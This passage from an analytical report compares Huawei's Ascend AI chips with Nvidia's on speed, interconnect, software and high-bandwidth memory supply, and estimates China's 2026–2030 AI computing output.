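where *P* is its rated speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth, and *I* is the number of operations the task performs for each byte it reads from memory. When a language model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, it uses each byte many times, so arithmetic is usually the limit. When it writes the answer, a stage called decode, it has to read its weights (the numbers it learned in training) again for every token, which is a word or part of one. Memory is then usually the limit. Applying the formula to the 8-bit speeds above gives these ceilings, in petaflops:

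| Chip | 100 operations per byte | 1,000 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.34 | 1.98 |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2.2 | 17.5 |

On the memory-bound task in the first column, the 950DT is faster than the H100 and half as fast as the B300. On the task in the second column, it is half as fast as the H100 and less than a quarter as fast as the B300. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. This split also saves scarce memory.

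Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI accelerators in China in 2025, far more than Alibaba's T-Head (265,000) or Cambricon and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin (116,000 each), according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that MetaX began mass-producing its C600 in May, using what the company says is a fully domestic process. Moore Threads has adapted its software to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which makes its chips more useful but gives little indication of how fast they run those models.

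### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2025 Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027. A year later it split the product into two versions and scheduled both for earlier release. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The specifications below come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which took them from The Register.

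| Chip | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | none given | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 TB/s |

The new dates weaken Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's lead per chip will reach about 17.5 times in 2027. That figure matches the ratio of Rubin's 35 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic to the Ascend 950's 2 petaflops. If the 960DT arrives on time with 4 petaflops, the ratio will be about 9.

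Even so, Huawei would remain years behind. The Ascend 980 would be slower at 4-bit arithmetic in 2029 than Rubin was in 2026. At 8 bits, the Ascend 970 of 2028 would be slower than the B300 of 2025. Part of the planned 4-bit gain comes from a design change. The 950DT handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and the 970 is supposed to raise that ratio to almost four. Huawei has lowered its 8-bit target for the 970 from 4 petaflops to 3.6.

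The 960DT's earlier launch date suggests that Huawei's designers are ahead of schedule, as the acceleration case would predict, but it doesn't show how many chips Huawei can produce. Huawei will need SMIC's wafers and a lot of fast memory to supply many customers.

### Linking hundreds or thousands of chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips running it constantly exchange data. Engineers call the group of chips that shares the fastest network a scale-up domain. Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 chips in a single rack and connects them with copper cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches.

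Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, almost twice as much as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. They judged Huawei to be a generation behind Nvidia in chips but arguably a generation ahead in scale-up networks. The performance figures compare whole systems, and Huawei's contains 768 logic dies to Nvidia's 144.

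The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented it in September 2025. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's coming NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. The 144 referred to dies, and Nvidia has since renamed the system after its 72 packages. Counted by package, the Atlas 950 would have 114 times as many chips, so Xu's figures imply that each Nvidia package is about 17 times as fast as a 950DT.

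Huawei has shown a smaller machine than the one Xu described. In July 2026 it exhibited an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, and by September it had begun selling 950-series systems in volume, 华尔街见闻 reports. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs, but that count includes the older 384-chip systems. Huawei's plans for the next generation have also changed. In 2025 Xu promised a system with 15,488 Ascend 960 chips, but ServerNews describes one with up to 4,096.

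### Why 8,192 chips and 72 chips aren't comparable

Buyers can't tell from a scale-up domain's size how quickly its chips can exchange data. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for how fast each chip can send data.

| System | Chips | Sending speed per chip | Can all chips send at full speed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |
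| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No |

In the Atlas 950, each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Data sent to a distant chip travels over links shared with many other chips. Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross between pods. Bandwidth drops more abruptly in Nvidia's network, where a Blackwell chip can send 0.9 terabytes a second inside its rack but only 0.1 outside it.

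A hypothetical limit shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose the links out of each pod can carry a quarter of what its chips can send. If a share *x* of all traffic leaves the pod, each chip can send 0.25/*x* terabytes a second, up to its own limit of 1.0. When every chip sends equally to all the others, seven-eighths of the traffic leaves the pod and the speed falls to 0.29 terabytes a second, slower than in the CloudMatrix 384. If software keeps 80 percent of the traffic inside each pod, every chip can send at full speed.

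Large domains therefore suit work that programmers can divide so that most traffic stays local. Mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek's recent ones, are the best candidates. They contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and more memory for users' requests. The messages between chips are also small, so low delay matters more than high bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow the gap with Nvidia on such work, but finds too few results from real use to conclude that the gap has closed.

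### The cost in power and reliability

Patel and colleagues estimate that the CloudMatrix 384 uses 4.1 times as much power as the GB200 rack and 2.5 times as much per operation. They consider this tolerable in China, which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to the American grid's total.

Electricity is a small expense compared with the price of Huawei's system. If the Nvidia rack draws about 140 kilowatts, Huawei's system draws about 570, or 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $400,000 a year, around 5 percent of the system's reported price of $8.2 million. Advanced dies and memory are in much shorter supply in China than electricity, and a system that replaces one fast chip with several slow ones uses more of both.

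Reliability is a harder problem. Copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, so Huawei uses optical links. These need transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back and fail more often than copper cables. The CloudMatrix 384 has 6,912 transceivers. If each lasted a million hours on average, one would fail about every six days. Nvidia designed a 256-chip optical system for the H100 in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

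Huawei (2025) acknowledges that larger clusters have usually wasted more of their computing power and suffered more interruptions during training. The company says its new systems detect a broken optical path and switch to another within about 100 nanoseconds, without disrupting programs, and that it has made its optical links 100 times more reliable. For its 4,096-chip system, Huawei plans to replace 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 units mounted closer to the chips. Fewer parts should mean fewer failures, but customers haven't published failure rates that would test Huawei's claims.

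### Where CANN falls short of CUDA

CUDA's compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip. Its libraries contain kernels, small programs that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for common operations such as multiplying matrices. Other parts move data between chips and help engineers find what is slowing a program down. CANN has counterparts to most of these tools, but far fewer people have used it, so more of its faults remain undiscovered.

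Good software can improve performance as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of CANN. Yu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One graded tens of thousands of answers from each of twenty other models, and the other answered questions about images. To get both working, Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, the program that served the models. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have made the models faster but produced errors.

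One of the bugs corrupted the model's answers without an error message. It appeared only when Yu split the model into two consecutive stages on different chips. This arrangement is common on Nvidia's hardware, but the Ascend software's developers had apparently not tested it with this model. Under heavy load the chips also stopped with low-level faults, and Yu had to add a program that restarted the service.

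Both models eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8 percent on MMMU, a test of questions about pictures and diagrams, at least as high as the reference version. Yu didn't run the same work on Nvidia's chips, so the study shows how hard it was to move the models but not how the chips compare in speed. The image model was also an unusual combination that would have needed some adaptation on any chip.

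Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) on eight Ascend 910Bs. The training worked only after the researchers turned off PyTorch's automatic compiler, which the Ascend software didn't support. Triton, a language for writing kernels without detailed knowledge of the chip, has an Ascend version. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) found Triton kernels far slower than those in Huawei's own library, so developers who want speed still have to write code specifically for Ascend.

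### How use improves the software

The acceleration case assumes that customers improve a supplier's products by reporting faults. CUDA improved this way, and Epoch AI argues that CANN could too, since a shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to get more out of each one. In an early sign of this, Xu says Huawei's engineers spent the first four months of 2025 improving inference on Ascend after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular, and that customers raised many problems.

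Older Ascend chips apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at a time, which is efficient but awkward to program. The Ascend 950 adds a second method, in which many small threads run the same program on different data. CUDA works this way, so engineers who know CUDA should find the 950 more familiar.

Huawei is spending heavily to attract developers. It promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, but only open interfaces for the compiler. It also pledged 1,500 petaflops of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reports a budget of 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year for five years. The blog quotes Xu's reasoning: "If it's widely used, an ecosystem will emerge." Publishing the code lets a user like Yu repair a fault without waiting for Huawei, but repairs that never reach the official version add to the confusion.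 Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

### Training on Chinese chips

Training is a harder test of a new chip platform than inference. Thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, so one fault can stop them all, and a small numerical error can spoil the model. An inference service can be split across many separate groups of chips, so restarting one group affects only some users.

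In the best-known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for R2, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Neither company has published a technical account, so it isn't clear whether the chips, the network or the software caused the failure.

Huawei reports training large models of its own on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 8,192 of the chips with 13.2 trillion tokens of text. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 chips, whose performance Huawei calls comparable to DeepSeek R1's. The papers are good evidence that training at this scale is possible on Ascend, but weaker evidence that it is practical for others, since Huawei designs the chips, writes CANN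 and could shape the models to suit both.

The second paper reports a model FLOPs utilization of 30 percent. This is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful work:

utilization = 6 × *N* × *T* / (*C* × *P*),

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, *T* is the number of tokens it processes per second, *C* is the number of chips and *P* is the rated speed of each. The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter and token.

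For comparison, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent of rated speed for a training run on Nvidia B300s. The models differ, and a faster chip is harder to keep busy, so these percentages don't make Ascend the better platform. At 21 percent, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations a second. If Huawei used 910Bs, which are rated at roughly 300 to 380 trillion, each did only about 100 trillion.

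DeepSeek-V3, a leading model at the end of 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. At those speeds and without interruptions, 6,000 Ascend chips would need about 63 days and 6,000 B300s about 13. Two months is acceptable for one run, but it is a serious handicap for a company that wants to try many ideas or train a model that needs ten times as much computation.

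Other Chinese companies say they have trained models on domestic chips. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend servers, and iFlytek says it trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware. Both are company claims, and GLM-Image is far smaller than a leading language model.

The choices of the strongest developers are better evidence. DeepSeek and its closest Chinese rivals still train largely on Nvidia's chips, then use more domestic chips to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). So far, the evidence on training favors the slowdown case.

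### Running finished models

Huawei's results are much closer to Nvidia's in inference. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei reports that its system produced 1,943 tokens a second per 910C during decode when running DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek had reported an average of about 1,850 per chip for its own service on Nvidia H800s. Huawei's figure comes from a tuned test, while DeepSeek's comes from daily public use. Huawei's result is still plausible, because decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is nearly the same on the two chips. But Huawei's engineers achieved it on a model they know well, and Yu's experience with a newer model was very different.

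The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek now plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Together, the chips would equal about 84,000 H100s in rated 8-bit speed and about 190,000 in memory bandwidth. DeepSeek gave up on training R2 with Ascend, so an order of this size is the strongest sign yet that Huawei's systems are good enough for inference, though DeepSeek can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips instead.

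Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so the two would be equally good value for decode before the cost of power and software. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, telling customers that components are in short supply. If the $20,000 was the old price, a dollar now buys about 38 percent less memory bandwidth from Huawei than from Nvidia.

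## Memory supply and the total computing power China produces

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for most of the Ascend 950DT's rising price. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria calls HBM China's key bottleneck in making advanced AI chips. Multiplying the gigabytes of HBM Huawei can get by the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte gives a good estimate of how much computing power it can produce.

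### Why AI chips need stacked memory

A chip running a language model must read the model's weights from memory for every token it generates. For a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, that is 70 gigabytes per token. A chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can generate at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, and one that reads 1.6 terabytes a second at most 23. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each read for all of them, but slow memory still leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

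Memory bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. An ordinary DDR5 module for a server has 64 connections, each running at about 6.4 gigabits a second, or 51 gigabytes a second in total. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, has 1,024 connections at the same speed, which gives 819 gigabytes a second. A circuit board has no room for so many wires, so the stacks have to sit right beside the logic die.

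Manufacturers build a stack in five main steps:

1. A factory makes a wafer of DRAM dies, etches thousands of narrow holes into it and fills them with copper.
2. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometers, thinner than a sheet of paper.
3. It tests the dies, cuts them apart and throws away the bad ones.
4. It piles eight or more good dies on a base die and joins them with tiny solder bumps.
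5. It tests the finished stack and sends it to a packaging plant.

Such thin dies crack and warp easily, and one bad joint ruins every die in the stack. If each die joins successfully with probability *p*, a stack of *n* dies works with probability *p*^*n*. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 70 percent of CXMT's eight-high HBM3 stacks survive assembly, which makes *p* about 0.956. At the same *p*, 59 percent of twelve-high stacks would survive.

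CXMT loses even more memory before stacking begins. Wang and colleagues put the yield of its HBM dies at 35 percent, compared with 85 to 90 percent for ordinary DRAM of that generation in mature production. The overall yield is then 0.35 × 0.70, or about 25 percent. Without the testing in step 3, only about one in 4,400 eight-die stacks would be free of bad dies.

### The foreign stockpile

Chinese firms bought most of their HBM abroad before the American rule of December 2024 took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Samsung shipped seven million of those in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline. It had failed to win much business from Western chip designers, and its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

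Epoch AI has estimated how much was left at the start of 2026, assuming that each stack holds 16 gigabytes:

- The 13 million stacks held 208 million gigabytes, and Huawei got 80 percent of that, or 166 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei built about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Since one package in five failed, these used up 122 million gigabytes.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

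Smuggled memory probably went into some of the 2025 chips, which would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026 and then run out of memory. The smuggling figure is speculative, as Epoch AI derived it from unusual revenue jumps at two distributors of Samsung products.

Smugglers still bring restricted memory into China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a November investigation by The Information into one of their methods. Under American rules, whether a package needs a license depends on its processor, so a small design firm has packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea or Southeast Asia attach good memory to a processor too weak to need one. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory, cracking many of the stacks. A broker in Shenzhen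 said the price of one unit of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The evidence comes from anonymous dealers, and nobody knows how much memory gets through.

Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. ServerNews reports that the chip carries 288 gigabytes, which would take eight twelve-high stacks of HBM3E. At the broker's price, those stacks would cost $32,000, almost as much as a whole 950DT.

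### CXMT and XMC

China's domestic HBM comes from CXMT and from XMC, a much smaller chipmaker in Wuhan. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote far more of its capacity to HBM over the next few years. The table gives wafer starts per month at the end of each year.

| Year | All CXMT memory | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
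| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Little of the 2026 increase will reach customers in 2026. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so wafers started after July count toward 2027. Because of this delay and the gradual expansion, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM at a quarter of what the year-end capacity would imply.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to avoid HBM. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory so expensive that the company's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer for HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing describes how the company will spend 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) and doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues included government pressure in the forecast that produced the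 increase in the table. Memory suppliers have better-paying customers elsewhere, which weakens the acceleration case's assumption that suppliers will emerge if customers are guaranteed.

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. At the end of October, two people familiar with the plans said CXMT would start production even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix (Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026)). One expected limited production to begin within two months, and one said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4.

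The weaker performance could be a problem for the 950DT, because Huawei advertises 4 terabytes a second from four stacks and four standard HBM3 stacks provide only about 3.3. One way around this is to add connections. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins of Samsung* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present its own HBM design, with 4,096 data connections per stack, at a conference in February 2027. HBM4 has 2,048, so Huawei could match its bandwidth with each connection running at half the speed. Huawei hasn't yet shown that anyone can mass-produce the design.

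### The two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei has also reduced its need for HBM by putting it only in the 950DT. The 950PR, the version for reading prompts, uses the same logic dies with slower memory.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a type of HBM, but hasn't said who makes it or how. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheap, low-power memory in phones. The 950PR has as much memory as the older 910C but half the bandwidth. In an image said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR went into volume production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

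In September 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models, both for large-scale inference and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model writes huge numbers of practice answers during training. They were right that LPDDR is too slow for writing answers, but a large service can process prompts on one group of chips and write answers on another, so slow memory is still useful for the prompts. Huawei seems to be keeping this split, since its 2026 roadmap divides the next generation the same way and gives the 960PR only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth.

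The 950PR hasn't escaped the shortage entirely. Its price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Ordinary memory has become expensive too.

### Huawei's total output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, by adding up the memory available for each type. To convert the chip count into computing power, it divides each chip's rated FP8 speed by the H100's. The 910C has no built-in support for FP8, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's instead.

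| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.81 | 350,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| **All** | | **1,500,000** | | **890,000** |

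Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents; the difference comes from rounding. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is between six and seven times as powerful, so its total output is roughly 25 times Huawei's. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, Huawei reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's output.

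About 44 percent of Huawei's total depends on foreign HBM, and most of that comes from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once.

The least certain rows are those for the 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of the year. The first cluster built with it started work in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, enough for fewer than 4,000 chips at more than 250,000 yuan each. In June, CXMT was struggling to supply HBM3 steadily, and in November it was still preparing limited production of HBM3E. Making 320,000 950DT chips by the end of December looks ambitious. But if Huawei made none, its output would fall only from 3.8 to about 3.2 percent of Nvidia's.

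### How an earlier forecast turned out

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They wrote that without more foreign memory, Huawei couldn't make a million chips that year and its output would fall. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is at least five times their figure for chips with Chinese HBM, but most of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

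The forecast and Epoch AI nearly agree on domestic HBM. The 910Cs in the forecast would have contained 32 to 38 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs, in the smaller of the chip's two versions, contain 23 million gigabytes. Epoch AI also assumes that other designers take a quarter of CXMT's HBM, and adding their share brings the total to about 30 million.

The other 1.26 million chips come from sources that Patel and colleagues left out of their forecast or expected to be gone. The 950PR, which needs no ordinary HBM, accounts for 750,000 of them. The 910Cs account for another 430,000, because the foreign stockpile lasted longer than forecast. The last 80,000 depend on smuggling, which the forecast explicitly excluded.

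If Epoch AI's estimate holds, the forecast was about right on Chinese memory but wrong about Huawei's ability to work around the shortage. But the workaround produced a chip, the 950PR, that is slower than the 910C. As a result, Huawei's unit output nearly doubles from about 800,000 in 2025, while its total computing power grows by only about half, from roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents.

### What China could make with its own HBM

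The stockpile's exhaustion makes Huawei more dependent on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce 240,000 950DTs in 2026 (the third row of the table), equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are nearly 200 times as much. For 2028, Epoch AI expects just under 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei and nearly 100 million from Nvidia.

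Total computing power equals the amount of usable memory multiplied by the computing power attached to each gigabyte. The gap between the companies divides in the same way:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in output per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
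| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **about 71×** | **about 32×** |

The memory gap shrinks by a factor of nearly seven in two years, which fits the acceleration case. But most of that gain disappears because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, as in the slowdown case. Nvidia is also responding to the memory shortage by spreading the same memory over more computing power. It first planned about a terabyte for its Rubin Ultra chip, and Epoch AI now assumes 256 gigabytes. Huawei is instead increasing memory faster than speed. Its 960DT has twice the 8-bit speed of the smaller 950DT but three times the memory, so each gigabyte supports a third less arithmetic.

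Huawei compares better with Nvidia on total bandwidth, which matters more than computing power when a model generates answers. The total bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, while their computing power stays near 1 percent.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- CXMT expands its HBM capacity as Wang and colleagues expect.
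- Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028.
- XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT, all of it for Huawei.
- Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in the next two years.
- Memory, and not logic dies or packaging, limits Huawei's production. If something else runs out first, the figures are upper bounds.

Epoch AI finds a more than 20-fold gap even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges. If CXMT doubled its output, Huawei would still be at about 2 percent.

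Smuggling memory on a huge scale would raise Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls this implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. The Shenzhen broker's price works out to $110 to $170 per gigabyte, depending on stack size, which would raise the cost to at least $300 billion.

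In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Other memory makers, such as SwaySure, contribute. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. This rough estimate also assumes that Huawei's Ascend 980 has 384 gigabytes of memory and is twice as fast as the chip before it.

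### Other Chinese designers

Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power. On that basis, all Chinese chip designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or nearly 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

Judging by unit counts, the others may matter more. Cambricon alone is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, though Tom's Hardware warns that it needs SMIC's wafers and large amounts of HBM to reach that number. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, has doubled its shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's developer, to 100,000 chips this year, partly by supplying chips it had meant to use itself.

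Without foreign HBM, these companies would mostly compete with Huawei for the same memory. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei receives about two-thirds of all Chinese HBM in 2028. If the other designers used the rest as well as Huawei used its share, China's total would be about 1.5 percent of Nvidia's output instead of 1 percent. A full comparison would also add Google, AMD and Amazon to the American side.

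### Is SMIC the tighter limit?

Some analysts think China will run short of logic dies before memory, as Liang and Li argued in July about SMIC's 7nm-class lines. TechInsights, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), accepts that N+3 works for phone chips but doesn't consider it viable for data center chips, because it expects low yields on their much larger dies. This objection applies less to the 950, whose dies are fairly small. SMIC expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*), but that could reflect a shortage of either logic dies or memory.

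The 钛媒体 column *华为43%，寒武11%* says that Huawei has 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity and Cambricon has 11 percent. If China makes fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, as Nikkei's sources said in February, Huawei would get fewer than 8,600. It would need 11,000 to 17,000 for 40 million phones and its planned 950 chips, so either SMIC has expanded, Huawei is making fewer phones, or one of the figures is wrong. If China makes 60,000 wafers a month, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, the same share would give Huawei 25,800, which is more than enough.

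American policy has recently made logic chips scarcer. Other Chinese phone makers have been sending their orders to TSMC rather than SMIC. But the Economic Observer explains that under a rule in force since November 19, foundries and packaging companies can no longer clear a chip by its transistor count if the designer is based in China. New designs at 16nm and below now need a license unless the US government has already classified the chip as uncontrolled. TSMC has reportedly paused the affected orders, though it hadn't answered the newspaper's questions.

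If designers brought 10 million phone chips a year back to SMIC, each the size of Huawei's, they would need about 2,100 to 2,800 wafers a month. Huawei's entire 2026 production of 950s needs 2,300 to 5,200 wafers a month. The designers would first have to adapt their chips to SMIC's less advanced processes, so any resulting shortage of capacity would take time to develop.

For now, the more direct evidence suggests that memory is scarcer than logic dies. Huawei is asking customers to supply their own HBM, which would make little sense if it had no logic dies to pair with it. Buyers are paying several times the world price for smuggled HBM stacks, and CXMT is starting production even though at least 70 percent of its output is unusable. Patel and colleagues also noted that in 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, not those on lithography machines or TSMC.

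Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies, so Huawei could turn many 950PRs into the more valuable 950DT if it had enough HBM. HBM therefore limits how many chips Huawei can make for training and generating answers. It doesn't limit the number of 950PRs, which make up half of this year's units. SMIC's wafer supply may well limit those instead.

By 2030, SMIC's wafer production, rather than memory, could limit the output of all Ascend chips. Two Ascend 950 dies together provide about half the computing power of an H100. At that rate, and if 20 percent of packages fail, matching Epoch AI's 2028 estimate of Chinese HBM supply would take only about 4,000 to 9,000 advanced wafers a month, depending on yield. Matching its optimistic case for 2030 would take 42,000 to 140,000, even on SMIC's denser N+4 process. Better chip designs would reduce those numbers, but the upper one exceeds China's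 entire reported goal of 100,000 wafers a month, which would also have to cover phone chips.

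## How far the Chinese and Western hardware markets have separated

Chinese factories can't yet supply all the AI chips that Chinese companies want, so the US and Chinese governments decide much of what those companies use. In 2025 and 2026, each government at times blocked sales that the other allowed. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China, but Chinese companies were still using many of its chips.

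### Two governments and one market

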